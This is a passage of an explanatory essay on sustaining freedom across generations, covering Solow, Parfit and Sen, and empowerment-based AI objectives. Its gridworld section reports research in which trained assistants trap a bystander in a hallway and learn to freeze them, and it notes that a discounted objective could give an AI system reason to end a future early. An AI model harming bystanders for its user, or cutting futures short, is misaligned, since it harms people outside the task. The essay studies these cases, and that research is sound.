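The model also assumes that enough machinery can make up for almost any shortage of the resource. In year 380, the economy produces as much from 250 kilograms as it once did from 100 tonnes. The ecological economist Herman Daly objected that machines and resources usually have to be used together, so extra sawmills are little use without timber. If people can produce only so much from a tonne, however good their machines, then a finite stock can yield only a finite amount of output, and no constant level of consumption could last for ever.

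### Population growth

A growing population makes constant consumption per head much harder to sustain. Suppose the population of 100 grows by 1 per cent a year, and each person produces 1 unit of output. As more people share the finite stock, each person's use of the resource must keep falling, and capital per head must keep rising to make up for it.

But newcomers need capital too. With 4 units of capital per head, equipping them takes 0.04 units of output per head each year. With 100 units per head, it would take all output. Capital per head therefore can't rise beyond 25 times its starting level while output per head stays at 1. At that level each person would still need about 1.6 kilograms of the resource a year, and the population would double every 70 years, so total use would grow until the stock ran out.

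The same thing happens at any steady percentage rate of population growth if techniques don't improve. A lower rate only delays it. Hartwick (1977) showed in *Population Growth, Technical Progress, Intergenerational Equity and the Investment of Resource Rents* that technical progress can prevent it. If improvements make capital more productive at the same percentage rate as the population grows, investing the rents still keeps consumption per head constant.

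Without technical progress, the population can still grow for ever if its growth rate keeps falling. Tapan Mitra worked out in 1983 how much growth a finite resource allows. In 2007 he, Geir Asheim, Hartwick and two co-authors studied what they called "quasi-arithmetic" growth, in which the population rises like a power of time. In the Cobb–Douglas model used here, the exponent must be less than a/b − 1. That limit is 1 in the example, so the population can grow like the square root of time.

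Suppose the population doubles after 60 years, triples after 160 and quadruples after 300. Under one workable plan, the economy starts by using 50 tonnes of the resource a year instead of 100 and invests about a third of its output. Each person can then consume about 0.57 units a year for ever, even though the population never stops growing. That is nearly 30 per cent less than the 0.8 units each person could consume if the population stayed constant. The first 100 people bear much of this burden because they have to save for descendants who will outnumber them.

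More people can also widen everyone's options. Anyone can use a method of making vaccines or solar cells without leaving less of it for others, and a larger population may contain more people who invent such methods. It can also support more specialised jobs and services, such as a cello teacher in a town that was once too small for one. Whether these gains outweigh the pressure on resources depends on what the additional people learn and invent, which Solow's basic model leaves out.

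### Total wealth or wealth per head?

Economists often check whether a country is leaving enough by adding up its assets, including machines, education, minerals and forests. They value each asset by how much an extra unit would add to people's well-being now and later. Dasgupta and Mäler (2001), in *Intertemporal Welfare Economics in Imperfect Economies*, concluded that total wealth is the right measure if the population is constant. They favoured wealth per head for a changing population, provided that doubling every input, including people, doubles output.

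Total wealth and wealth per head can move in opposite directions. If a country's wealth grows by 2 per cent a year and its population by 3 per cent, after 25 years it will have 64 per cent more wealth in total but 22 per cent less per head.

Arrow, Dasgupta and Mäler (2003), in *The genuine savings criterion and the value of population*, examined when wealth per head is enough. They argued that population should be one of the stocks that describe the economy, alongside capital and resources, because it affects production and, under the total rule for welfare, the amount of well-being to be added up. If the population grows at a steady percentage rate and doubling every input doubles output, dividing everything by the number of people removes the need to track population separately. But they pointed out that real populations don't grow at a steady rate and cannot do so for ever.

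Outside that special case, an economist who uses the total rule must value changes in population. An extra person adds their own well-being to the total but may leave others with less capital and fewer resources. A high enough value on population growth can make up for falling wealth per head, which leads back towards the Repugnant Conclusion. Arrow and colleagues also studied a rule based on average well-being over the long run. Wealth per head has a clearer role under this rule, although the rule still needs assumptions about how the population grows.

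The World Bank's "genuine saving" measures the change in total assets. It covers machines, buildings, human capital, minerals, energy, forests and the build-up of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. *Sustaining Economic Welfare*, a World Bank paper, notes that genuine saving can be positive while wealth per head is falling. A government that looked only at genuine saving could therefore believe it was leaving enough for the next generation even though each member would inherit less.

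In *Are We Consuming Too Much?* (2004), Arrow, Dasgupta and several other researchers measured wealth per head, allowing for population growth and technical change. They found that it was falling in some poor regions because investment in people and machines did not make up for the loss of natural resources. The figures show that the problem can arise in real economies, though they are more than twenty years old and do not show that total wealth was rising in the same regions.

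### Can a machine replace a forest?

A generation can consume as much as its parents and still have fewer options. Suppose a village has a forest where each person can do one of ten things on a free day, such as climbing or watching owls. Everyone also earns enough to buy one of ten goods, which makes 10 × 10 = 100 combinations. The village then fells the forest and builds a factory that doubles everyone's income. People can now buy any two different goods, so they consume twice as much but have 45 combinations instead of 100.

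If income tripled instead, they could choose any three of the ten goods, which makes 120 combinations. By a plain count, the factory would then more than make up for the forest. Nehring and Puppe's measure, which gives weight to variety, could lead to a different result, because under it more factories would not make up for the lost wilderness unless they brought something new.

In a 1991 lecture, Solow argued that we should leave later generations the option or capacity to be as well off as we are, which doesn't require leaving them any particular mine or forest. He made an exception for unique places such as Yosemite, which he thought people might reasonably want to preserve for their own sake. On his view, we may replace most other resources with machines if the machines give later people the same capacity.

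When we don't know what later people will want, leaving them money and skills has an advantage over leaving them a stock of one resource. Money and skills have many uses, and people can put them to new ones as tastes and techniques change. For example, a generation that left a whale-oil reserve in 1850 would have done less for its great-grandchildren than one that left good schools.

The philosopher Brian Barry argued instead that later generations should have as wide a range of opportunities as we do, and be able to live by their own ideas of a good life, including ones in which nature matters. He rejected satisfaction as the standard because people can get used to having less. If children grew up with plastic trees and liked them, a survey of their satisfaction would not show that they had lost the chance to walk in a wood.

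Barry also thought that people should take responsibility for the size of their own population. If a later generation chose to have large families and so had less for each child, its ancestors would not necessarily have left too little. This would limit what early generations had to save in the square-root example. But the children of those large families would have less, even though they did not choose how many siblings to have.

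Amartya Sen, who criticised simple option counting, argued that we should sustain people's freedoms as well as their standard of living. He imagined later people who had no fresh air but were rich enough to match our overall standard of living. Sen thought they had lost a freedom that mattered in its own right and that their other comforts did not make up for it, although a measure that adds everything together would show no loss.

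Sen's standard needs a list of freedoms to protect. If every specific freedom were on it, no generation could use up anything, because burning a barrel of oil removes the option of burning that barrel later. Fresh air and clean water clearly belong on the list, but it is less clear whether a particular valley does if thousands of others resemble it. By analogy with Garnett's point about freedom of assembly, what may matter is having enough valleys to walk in, so people could flood one for a reservoir but not all of them.

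Preserving something also keeps open the choice to use it later. The villagers' children could still fell an inherited forest and build a factory, but they could not turn a factory back into an old forest. This favours leaving the forest when its value is uncertain. But if each generation left everything untouched, its successors would inherit all the resources and none of the machines or knowledge that make them useful.

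### Parfit's non-identity problem

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* describes a community that must choose between conserving its resources and depleting them. Depletion would make life slightly better for two centuries and much worse for many centuries after that. It would also affect whom people met and when they had children, so after a few generations different people would be alive than under conservation.

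Suppose Zara is born 250 years after the community chooses depletion. Her life is worth living, but she has far fewer options than people had before. If the community had conserved its resources, Zara would never have been born, so we can't say that depletion left her less free than she would otherwise have been.

This is also a problem for Nozick's regress when the settlers belong to different generations. Z was already in the valley when Y claimed the last field, so Y's claim took away a liberty Z had, but Zara never had the liberty to use what her ancestors burned. To say that they left her too little, we need a baseline other than her own earlier situation or the life she would have had under another policy.

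One baseline is the freedom that other people would have had in her place. Parfit proposed that, when the same number of people would live either way, the outcome is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived. We can apply this principle to freedom. Suppose depletion leaves a thousand people in Zara's time with two options each, and conservation would have given a different thousand people eight each. Depletion then narrows the options of people at that time, even though no individual loses any. The total and average rules agree that the outcome is worse.

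Solow's standard withstands the non-identity problem for a similar reason. It compares consumption across generations, which are made up of different people whatever policy anyone chooses. We can therefore still say that Zara's generation has less than its ancestors had, though the problem remains an objection to saying that her ancestors harmed her.

Parfit's principle covers only choices that leave the number of people unchanged. Suppose depletion leads to 4,000 people with two options each, and conservation to 1,000 people with eight each. Depletion gives a larger total (4,000 bits against 3,000) but a smaller average (1 bit per person against 3). So whether depletion is worse for freedom depends on whether we compare totals or averages.

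Some philosophers say instead that Zara has a right to a minimum level of freedom, and that a policy can violate this right even if she would not exist without the policy. She would then have a complaint of her own. Parfit replied that someone in her position might be glad to be alive and willing to waive the right, since she would never have been born if it had been respected. But a right may still count for something until its holder waives it, and nobody can ask Zara before choosing the policy.

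Like the child complainants in the German climate case, Zara can also lose options after she is born, and the non-identity problem does not apply to that loss. But a claim based on such losses covers only a small part of what earlier generations use. In the numerical example, people use 1,500 of the 2,000 tonnes before year 60. If they had invested nothing in return, someone born that year could complain only about the 100 tonnes used during her first 20 years.

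Her parents could have complained about some of the earlier use, since they were alive for part of it. If they were also entitled to enough to provide for their own children, their claim would protect her indirectly, just as their parents' claim would protect them. A chain of such claims could connect generations that never meet, though it would break if one generation had no children or decided that it owed its children nothing.

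## AI assistants in shared gridworlds: helping one person at a bystander's cost

Earlier generations can unintentionally leave later ones with fewer options by thinking only of their own needs. Similarly, an AI assistant that works for only one of two people in a room can leave the other with fewer options. Researchers have studied this in gridworlds, small simulated floors made of squares. They measure each person's choice by empowerment, meaning how strongly a person's actions determine what happens next.

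### Measuring empowerment

In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) wanted one measure of how well placed an animal, person or robot is, whatever its goal. They suggested that sugar helps a bacterium, status a chimpanzee and money a person because each brings more options. They also pointed to the board game Othello, where strategy improved once players realised that having more moves available is usually an advantage.

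Counting actions is not enough, because two actions can have the same result and one action can have several. Empowerment therefore depends on how much the result would reveal about the action:

empowerment = max I(A; S).

Here A is a sequence of actions, S is what the agent perceives afterwards, and I is the mutual information between them in bits. The maximum is over every way of choosing actions, including at random. If each sequence always leads to the same result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results.

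Whether two results count as different depends on what the agent can perceive. In an example from Klyubin and colleagues, turning a page with the left hand or the right has the same result for someone who only looks at the page, but not for someone who also feels which hand moved. This is similar to Carter's problem of whether firing a gun with the left hand and firing it with the right count as one action or two.

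The maximum is a way of scoring a situation, and nobody has to behave in the way that achieves it. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in a survey also titled *Empowerment*, stress that even an agent trying to increase its empowerment acts differently. A simpler quantity, "effective" empowerment, takes the mutual information under one particular way of behaving. Suppose someone can step north, south, east or west, and stays put if something is in the way:

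| Position | Empowerment (the maximum) | Effective, if each move is equally likely | Effective, if they always make the same move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| East–west corridor | 1.58 bits | 1.5 bits | 0 bits |
| The same corridor with a box to the east | 1 bit | 0.81 bits | 0 bits |
| Boxed in on all sides | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The last column shows why the choice of behaviour matters. Someone who always walks west may have many other options, but their effective empowerment is zero because they never vary what they do.

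Empowerment appeals to designers of AI assistants because an assistant can try to raise it without knowing what the person wants. For example, it can clear a doorway without guessing where someone is going. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, trace this idea to a 2017 proposal by Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani to replace Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, partly by having robots keep a person's empowerment high. Yuqing Du and colleagues trained assistants with a rough substitute for human empowerment in 2020, and Vivek Myers and colleagues extended the approach in 2024.

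### A user, a bystander and an assistant

Most of this work involved one person and one assistant. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) added a bystander, who shares the space but whom the assistant does not serve. The first version of the paper appeared in November 2025 as *When Empowerment Disempowers*, by Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner.

The user and the bystander are both simulated. Each heads for a goal square and earns a point on reaching it. The goal then reappears somewhere else. Neither person's points depend on the other's, so they are not opponents. Boxes block their way, and the assistant can move the boxes. Some assistants have a body and must stand beside a box to push or pull it, while others can move any box without being on the grid. In some versions the assistant can also freeze the bystander.

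The main experiment used 400 random layouts on a 5-by-5 grid, in four conditions that gave the assistant different capabilities. Yang and colleagues trained assistants with two objectives. The first rewarded the assistant for raising the user's empowerment, without giving it either person's goal. The second rewarded the assistant for making the user more likely to reach their goal, which the assistant was given. They measured the bystander's empowerment three steps ahead, added it up over each run, and compared the total with the total under an assistant that acted at random. They counted the bystander as disempowered if the total was lower with the trained assistant.

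This happened in 27 to 96 per cent of layouts, depending on the condition and the objective. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues report 27 to 56 per cent for the empowerment objective, so the highest rates apparently came from assistants that knew the user's goal. One possible reason is that opening many routes for the user sometimes opens them for the bystander too, whereas an assistant clearing a single path has no reason to keep others open. More capable assistants did not always do more harm.

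The percentages show that the problem is easy to produce, but they aren't estimates of how common it would be in a home or hospital. The program that generates the layouts starts the user in a cramped spot beside boxes and keeps the other boxes off the bystander's shortest path. The user therefore has a lot to gain from the assistant, and the bystander starts with a clear route that they could lose.

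Yang and colleagues estimate empowerment by trying each possible first move equally often, letting everyone move at random for the remaining steps, and recording where the person ends up. This avoids giving a score of zero to people who walk straight to their goals, but it misses most of what a person could do by planning. In a long corridor, someone who chooses three steps left or right can end up on any of four squares, which gives 2 bits of empowerment. If they choose only the first step and the other two are random, their final position carries about 0.31 bits of information about that choice. Because the assistant also moves at random in these trials, the score mainly reflects where the assistant has already put the boxes, not how it would respond to the person next.

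Using a random assistant as the baseline is also debatable. A random assistant can block a corridor by accident, so a bystander might do better with a trained assistant than with a random one and still be worse off than with no assistant. *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* reports that dealing with an unpredictable agent lowers one's own empowerment, which suggests that a random assistant may be a low baseline.

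### How the bystander loses options

Yang and colleagues describe assistants that blocked a bystander's way, narrowed a passage, or trapped or immobilised a bystander. In one hand-designed layout, the assistant pushed a box that shut the bystander in a hallway. It could have pulled the box back but never did. Stepping aside without touching the box would have helped the user just as much, so the user gained nothing from the bystander's loss. This also counts against Steiner's claim that liberty only passes from one person to another.

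Letting the assistant push boxes but not pull them reduced its help to the user and left the harm to the bystander about the same. In another hand-designed layout, the assistant could freeze the bystander for four steps at a time, and it did so more often as training went on, although nobody had rewarded it for freezing anyone. Freezing raised the user's empowerment, perhaps because a frozen bystander can't get in the user's way.

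The hallway result did not depend on the two people wanting the same thing. Yang and colleagues made 110 versions of that layout by moving the goals and a key that people had to collect first. An assistant maximising the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway and stopped the assistant from pushing the box into place.

They also prove a theorem about when such losses occur. A trade-off action is one that raises the user's present and future empowerment, compared with the random assistant, and lowers the bystander's. Suppose a trained assistant takes five more of these actions than a random one would, and each costs the bystander at least 0.2 bits. The total loss is at least 1 bit. If everything else the assistant does gives the bystander at most 0.6 bits, the bystander ends up at least 0.4 bits worse off. (The theorem gives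 less weight to later actions, which this example ignores.)

The theorem is mostly arithmetic, since its conclusion is that the bystander loses overall when their losses exceed their gains. The proof depends only on the bystander's loss, though the user's gain explains why an assistant would choose such actions. Predicting harm in a new building would still require estimating how each action affects the bystander, and an assistant serving one user has no reason to collect that information. The theorem does make clear that an assistant can harm a bystander without intending to or knowing that the bystander exists.

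Real bystanders might avoid some of these losses. The simulated ones plan a path to their goals but do not learn how the assistant behaves. A real person shut in a hallway could shout, move the box or complain to the user. People could also start avoiding the hallway whenever the assistant was nearby, which would keep them from being trapped but also from using the hallway at those times.

### Adding the two people's empowerment

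In the main experiment, the assistant counted only one person's empowerment. The obvious remedy is to reward it for the sum of that person's and the bystander's empowerment, as Tessa van der Heiden and colleagues did in 2020 to improve coordination between artificial agents. Yang and colleagues tried this on the 106 hallway layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander.

The bystander's empowerment rose in 52 per cent of these layouts and did not change significantly in the other 48 per cent. A more detailed breakdown by Yang and colleagues reverses these shares, with 51 layouts where the bystander gained and 55 where they did not. The changes were small either way, so the remedy mostly prevented a loss. Where the bystander gained, their empowerment averaged about 2 per cent above its level with a random assistant, and in the other layouts it averaged 0.6 per cent below.

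With this protection, the user reached fewer goals across the 106 layouts than with an assistant that served only them, and the bystander reached more. In the original hallway layout, both still did better than with a random assistant. Yang and colleagues leave open whether this is a good trade. Someone who bought the assistant may think it is a poor one, while a hospital that has to look after everyone in the corridor may prefer it.

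An equal-weight sum doesn't guarantee that the bystander keeps anything. Suppose the assistant can clear the user's way quickly by pushing a box into a hallway, which leaves the user with 3 bits and the bystander with 1. A slower method leaves the user with 2.5 bits and the bystander with 2. The slower method has the higher sum, 4.5 bits to 4. But if the quick method gave the user 4 bits, it would have the higher sum, 5 bits to 4.5, even though the bystander would lose just as much as before.

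Changing the weight on the bystander's bits changes how much the user must gain to outweigh the bystander's loss. Any weight above 0.5 protects the bystander in the first case, but the second requires a weight above 1.5. Whatever weight the designers fix in advance, a large enough gain for the user will outweigh the bystander's loss. Yang and colleagues mention that the bystander's empowerment could be weighted but report results only for equal weights.

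Counting options in bits gives more weight to people with few options, but only up to a point. An assistant that adds up bits would be indifferent between leaving things as they are and cutting a bystander from two options to one to raise the user from eight to sixteen. An inequality-averse rule would favour leaving things as they are.

More bystanders would make it harder to balance their interests against the user's. With ten of them and equal weights, the assistant would give up a full bit for its user to spare each bystander a loss of just over a tenth of a bit. In a busy corridor, it might do very little for its user. It would also need to know what each bystander can do, which Yang and colleagues think may be unrealistic. They did not test layouts with several bystanders.

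### Bits that serve no goal

The sum can also go wrong because maximising even one person's empowerment can leave all of that person's possible goals out of reach, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove. In their example, a person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. The assistant can either make the goals reachable or give the person a board of seven switches that control nothing.

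With the switches, the person can flip any one of the seven or none at each of the three steps. That makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 sequences, or 9 bits. With the goals, the person can reach any one of the four at any step, or reach none, which makes 13 sequences, or about 3.7 bits. The assistant therefore prefers the switches, although with them the person cannot reach any goal. Adding more switches or more steps would widen the gap without limit.

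Disempower-Grid avoids this fault because its estimate records only where people end up, so a board of switches would add nothing. A measure for real homes would have to cover much more than position, so it could count the switches. Adding up several people's bits would not correct this, because an assistant could shut a bystander in a room and still raise the sum by giving them enough switches.

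Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, start instead by measuring how likely people are to reach the goals they might have. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues adopt this measure for a single person and show that it does not reward useless switches. They leave extending it to several people, each with private goals, for later work.

Outside gridworlds, there is little evidence yet about bystanders. *Who's in Charge?*, an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with the AI model Claude, uses the word "disempowerment" differently, to mean the risk that a conversation distorts users' beliefs or leads them to act against their own values. It found severe forms of that risk in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. That count would not include a colleague who can no longer book a meeting room because someone else's assistant has reserved every room.

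## A proposed AI objective that adds up human power across people and time

An assistant that counts only its user's empowerment can trap a bystander, and one that adds up both people's bits can still trap the bystander if the user gains enough. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and independent researcher Ram Potham propose an objective that gives such gains less and less weight as they grow. It counts everyone's power, now and later, and gives the most weight to people who have the least.

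That version dates from August 2026. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) had chosen several formulas because economists often use them or because they gave the AI system desirable incentives. The 2026 version derives most of the formulas from axioms, adds a parameter for uncertainty, and leaves open how strongly to favour the least powerful, which the 2025 version had fixed.

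| Quantity | How to calculate it | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Capability, C | Chance of attaining one goal, discounted for delay | γ between 0 and 1 |
| Individual power, I | log₂ of the sum of C<sup>ζ</sup> over goals | ζ above 1 |
| Present aggregate power, P | −log₂ of the sum of 2<sup>−ξI</sup> over people | ξ above 0 |
| Long-term power, L | −log₂ of an average over possible futures | γ<sub>r</sub> between 0 and 1; η and ρ above 0 |

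### One person's power

A goal here is any condition of the world that a person might want, such as their being at the market. The AI system uses a list of possible goals and a model of how each person would behave if they had each one. It does not try to learn which goals people actually have. The list must be broad enough that every possible state of the world meets at least one goal on it.

A person's capability for a goal is 1 if the world already meets that goal. Otherwise it is the average capability one step later, multiplied by γ. So if someone is sure to reach a goal in three steps, their capability is γ³. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their axioms allow other formulas here and that they chose the simplest.

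Suppose Paul is at home and γ is 0.9 per hour. Being at home has a capability of 1. He is sure to reach the market in two hours if he wants to, which gives 0.9² = 0.81. He has an even chance of getting into a concert in an hour, which gives 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. He can't reach the moon, which gives 0. His individual power is

I = log₂ Σ C<sup>ζ</sup>.

With ζ (zeta) set to 2, the sum is 1 + 0.66 + 0.20 = 1.86, so Paul has about 0.9 bits. If he could attain any of the first three goals for sure and without delay, he would have log₂3, or 1.58 bits, which is what counting his options would give.

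Four axioms lead to this formula:

- Under independence, if two situations give Paul the same chance of reaching the market, the size of that chance does not affect which situation gives him more power. Power must then depend on a sum with one term per goal.
- Under reliability preference, moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power. Each term must then rise faster and faster as the capability rises.
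- Under delay invariance, multiplying every capability by the same factor does not change which situation ranks higher. Each term must then be C<sup>ζ</sup>, with ζ above 1.
- Under composition additivity, if a person's life splits into two parts that don't affect each other, their power is the sum of their power in each part. This requires the logarithm.

Reliability makes a large difference. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses, each with two possible outcomes, has four goals with a capability of ½ each. With ζ = 2, the squared capabilities add up to 4 × ¼ = 1, which is 0 bits.

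Heitzig and Potham argue for ζ = 2 partly by symmetry. If a person fully controls which of eight outcomes occurs, they have 3 bits. If pure chance picks the outcome, setting ζ to 2 gives them −3 bits. But nobody's power can be negative if the world always meets at least one goal on their list, so the requirement for a broad list rules out the case this argument uses.

### From individual power to aggregate power

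Similar axioms lead to present aggregate power. Independence now means that if someone has the same power in two situations, how much they have does not affect which situation ranks higher. P must therefore depend on a sum with one term per person, and anonymity requires every term to use the same formula. Delay invariance then leaves three kinds of term. The term I gives the total rule in bits, 2<sup>ξI</sup> favours the powerful, and −2<sup>−ξI</sup> favours the powerless.

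Inequality aversion requires that P rises when power moves from someone with more to someone with less, as long as they don't trade places. "Disempowerment focus" requires that adding a person with unlimited power leaves P unchanged, whereas under the total rule such a person would make the total infinite. Only −2<sup>−ξI</sup> meets either requirement, so with a fixed number of people either axiom is enough to select it. The result is

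P = −log₂ Σ 2<sup>−ξI</sup>,

where ξ (xi) sets the strength of inequality aversion. If a person can attain any of n goals for sure, 2<sup>−ξI</sup> is 1/n<sup>ξ</sup>. With ξ = 1, we can therefore find P by adding up 1/n for everyone:

| Distribution | Total bits | Sum of 1/n | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 options and 1 option | 10 | 1.001 | −0.001 |
| 32 options each | 10 | 0.063 | 4 |
| 64 options each | 12 | 0.031 | 5 |

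The first two distributions have the same total in bits, but the equal one scores much higher under P. P's ranking is nearly the same as the ranking by total bits when ξ is close to zero, and as the ranking by the least free person's bits when ξ is very large.

The 2025 version set ξ to 1. Heitzig and Potham work out that, at this setting, two new options for one person can make up for taking one from someone else if both start with the same large number of options. If the person who gains starts with twice as many as the person who loses, it takes five new options.

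### Losing the last bit

Heitzig and Potham prove that their objective limits how far gains to some people can make up for another person's loss. If one person falls from 1 bit of power to 0, no gain to k other people who have 1 bit each can make up for it if k is at most 2<sup>ξ</sup> − 1. When ξ = 3, this limit is seven people.

For example, if eight people have 1 bit each, each contributes 2<sup>−3</sup>, or ⅛, to the sum, which comes to 1. If one of them drops to 0 bits, that person alone contributes 1. The other seven still contribute more than 0, however much power they gain, so the sum exceeds 1 and P falls.

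The protection weakens quickly after that. If eight others start with two options each, raising each of them above four is enough to outweigh the loss. Protecting one person's last bit against gains to eight billion others who start with 1 bit each would require a ξ of about 33.

Protection also depends on how free the others already are. With ξ = 3, one person's loss of their last bit adds ⅞ to the sum, while n<sup>−3</sup> is the most that a gain to someone with n options can take away:

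| Options each of the others starts with | Number of others whose gains can never outweigh the loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 |
| 4 | 56 |
| 8 | 448 |
| 1,024 | About 940 million |

Under this objective, almost no gain to very free people can therefore outweigh a loss to someone with little choice, but a gain to someone with no choice can. Taking one person's last bit to give 2 bits to someone with none would raise P.

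Heitzig and Potham concede that this much inequality aversion may look extreme, but defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights. With ξ = 3, it would be worth halving the options of nearly 134 million people, from 1,024 each to 512, to save one person's last bit, a choice between two options. Few people would miss half of 1,024 options as much as someone would miss their only choice, but the formula gives the same answer whether that choice is between two careers or two flavours of ice cream.

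### Sharing a fixed resource

If each unit of a resource gives whoever holds it one more bit, the objective favours an equal split. Each extra bit reduces a person's contribution to the sum by less than the bit before it, so a unit does the most good when it goes to whoever has fewer bits. Heitzig and Potham give the example of money that people can use to pay others to make independent choices in their favour.

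Nina and Paul's bicycle works in the same way, because each hour of control is worth one bit. If Nina owns it for both hours, she has four plans and Paul has one. With ξ = 1, the sum is ¼ + 1 = 1.25 and P is −0.32. If they take an hour each, the sum is ½ + ½ = 1 and P is 0. Both arrangements total two bits, but P is higher when they take an hour each.

Equal shares can be the wrong answer when a resource is useful only in large amounts. Suppose two people need the same course of treatment to walk again, half a course does nothing, and walking adds one bit of power. Splitting the course produces a sum of 1 + 1 = 2, while giving it all to one person produces ½ + 1 = 1.5. The objective favours the lower sum, so it favours treating one person, but it is indifferent about which.

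Heitzig and Potham illustrate concentration with a resource that gives m² bits to someone who holds m units. With one unit in total and ξ = 1, one person should get all of it. With two units, an equal split is best, because giving both to one person would leave the other with no choice.

People may also differ in how much they can do with a resource. Suppose Lena and Omar share six hours of help a day. Each hour gives Lena one bit, but Omar needs two hours for each bit because he uses a wheelchair in a town with few ramps.

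| Rule | Hours for Lena | Hours for Omar | Lena's bits | Omar's bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total bits | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| P with ξ = 1 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| P with ξ = 3 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 1.9 |

P gives Omar more hours than Lena, although he still ends up with less choice. Raising ξ moves the split closer to equal bits.

### Cohen's room again

The figures here come from applying Heitzig and Potham's formulas to Cohen's locked room, which they do not discuss. I assume that each of the ten people has two possible goals, being outside at the end of the day or being inside. For each person, I also assume that the other nine each pursue one of these goals at random, that everyone who wants to leave has an equal chance of getting the key, and that delays don't matter.

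Anyone who wants to stay can do so. If anyone wants to leave, one person gets out, so each of the ten has nearly a one-in-ten chance of getting out. Since each wants to leave only half the time, someone who wants to leave has nearly a one-in-five chance. With ζ = 2, each person's power is log₂(1² + 0.2²), or about 0.06 bits. On Sher's method, each would have 1 bit, because nobody actually tries to leave.

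| People who can leave | Chance of getting out, for someone who wants to | Power of each person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.06 bits |
| 2 | 40% | 0.21 bits |
| 5 | 88% | 0.82 bits |
| 10 | 100% | 1 bit |

The objective therefore ranks the open room above Cohen's without any separate idea of collective unfreedom or domination. Unlike Schmidt's account, it also assigns value to extra exits, and by its measure letting a second person out almost quadruples everyone's power.

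The result comes from averaging over what other people might want. This approach lies between Sher's method, which uses what they actually do, and the formal models that count only what a person can be sure of. The result also depends on which goals are listed. Suppose the list contains nineteen goals that can be met inside the room, such as reading and sleeping, and one of leaving. Each of the others then wants to leave only 5 per cent of the time, and the chance of getting out rises to 80 per cent. Each person has 4.30 bits of power in Cohen's room and 4.32 in the open one, so the lock hardly reduces measured power.

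O'Neill's objection to counting liberties applies here too, since dividing "staying" more finely changes the answer. Heitzig and Potham recognise the problem and suggest treating every possible state of the world as a goal. Someone would still have to decide how finely to divide those states in the model.

### Adding up over time and chance

Let P<sub>t</sub> be aggregate power t steps from now. The score for one possible future is

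T = −log₂ Σ γ<sub>r</sub><sup>t</sup> 2<sup>−ηP<sub>t</sub></sup>,

where γ<sub>r</sub> is the AI system's discount factor and η (eta) sets how strongly the objective favours steady power over time. Independence between moments again requires a sum.

The 2025 version required η to be greater than 1. Suppose two people live through two years. In one future, one person has 1 bit and the other has 2 bits in both years. In another, both people have 1 bit in the first year and 2 bits in the second. Heitzig and Potham wanted the AI system to favour the first, steadier future. Without discounting and with ξ = 1, it does so only if η is greater than 1. The two futures rank equally if η = 1, and the steadier one ranks lower if η is less than 1, which the 2026 version allows.

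The objective adds up power across people before it adds up over time, so a permanent underclass gets the same score as people taking turns at having less power. If Lena has 1 bit every year and Omar has 2, the score is the same as if they swapped places each year. Heitzig and Potham describe an alternative that calculates each person's lifetime power first. With ξ above 1 and no discounting, taking turns scores higher under that alternative. They chose to add across people first partly because economists use that order for comparisons across generations, and partly because it gives the AI system a reward at each step.

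The formula also gives longer futures lower scores, because every additional year in which people have limited power adds a positive amount to the sum, which lowers the score. With a discount of 0.99 a year and η = 1, a future with P at 0 throughout scores −3.3 if it lasts ten years and −4.2 if it lasts twenty. Designers would therefore need to compare futures of the same length. Otherwise, an AI system that could end a future early might have a reason to do so.

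To account for uncertainty, the objective raises each possible future's sum to an exponent ρ (rho), then averages the results. A larger ρ gives more weight to the worst futures. In Schmidt's gamble, two people each have an even chance of 2 or 4 bits, and Schmidt thought it fairer if both got the same result. This objective is indifferent when η × ρ equals 1. When it is above 1, the objective favours opposite results, because one person then always has 4 bits and aggregate power never falls to its lowest level.

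### Discounting later power

With a discount factor of 0.99 a year, power a century from now has a weight of 0.37, and power a thousand years from now has a weight of about 0.00004. Over the two decades at stake in the German climate case, the weight falls by less than a fifth. The length of a step matters as much as the factor. If 0.99 applied to each day instead, power a year from now would have a weight of under 0.03.

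Discounting can undo the protection of the last bit. With ξ = 3 and η = 1, giving one person four options instead of two for a year would not outweigh someone else losing their last bit in the same year. But it would outweigh about 2,900 people losing their last bit for a year, a thousand years later.

Heitzig and Potham discount goals because goals can become irrelevant over time. For aggregate power, they assume an impatience axiom, under which moving higher power to an earlier step must raise the score. They call most of their axioms about time standard and give no separate argument for this one.

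The case for equal weight across time can start from anonymity, which Heitzig and Potham also assume. Within a single year, it makes no difference who has the power, but someone living a century from now counts for about a third as much because of the date alone. The point about irrelevant goals does not justify this discount, since people in 2126 will have goals of their own. The risk of human extinction does not justify it either if the world model already includes that risk, because the objective averages over possible futures. Discounting is also not needed to keep the sum finite, because Heitzig and Potham assume a world that ends after finitely many steps.

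A common objection to giving future people equal weight is that a long future could outweigh everyone alive today, much as the first generation in a growing economy has to save for descendants who outnumber it. Inequality aversion limits that danger. With ξ = 3 and η = 1, suppose future people will have 10 bits each anyway. Over a billion of them would have to gain an eleventh bit for a year to make up for one person today losing their last bit for a year. Future people with no choice would still count heavily, which seems right.

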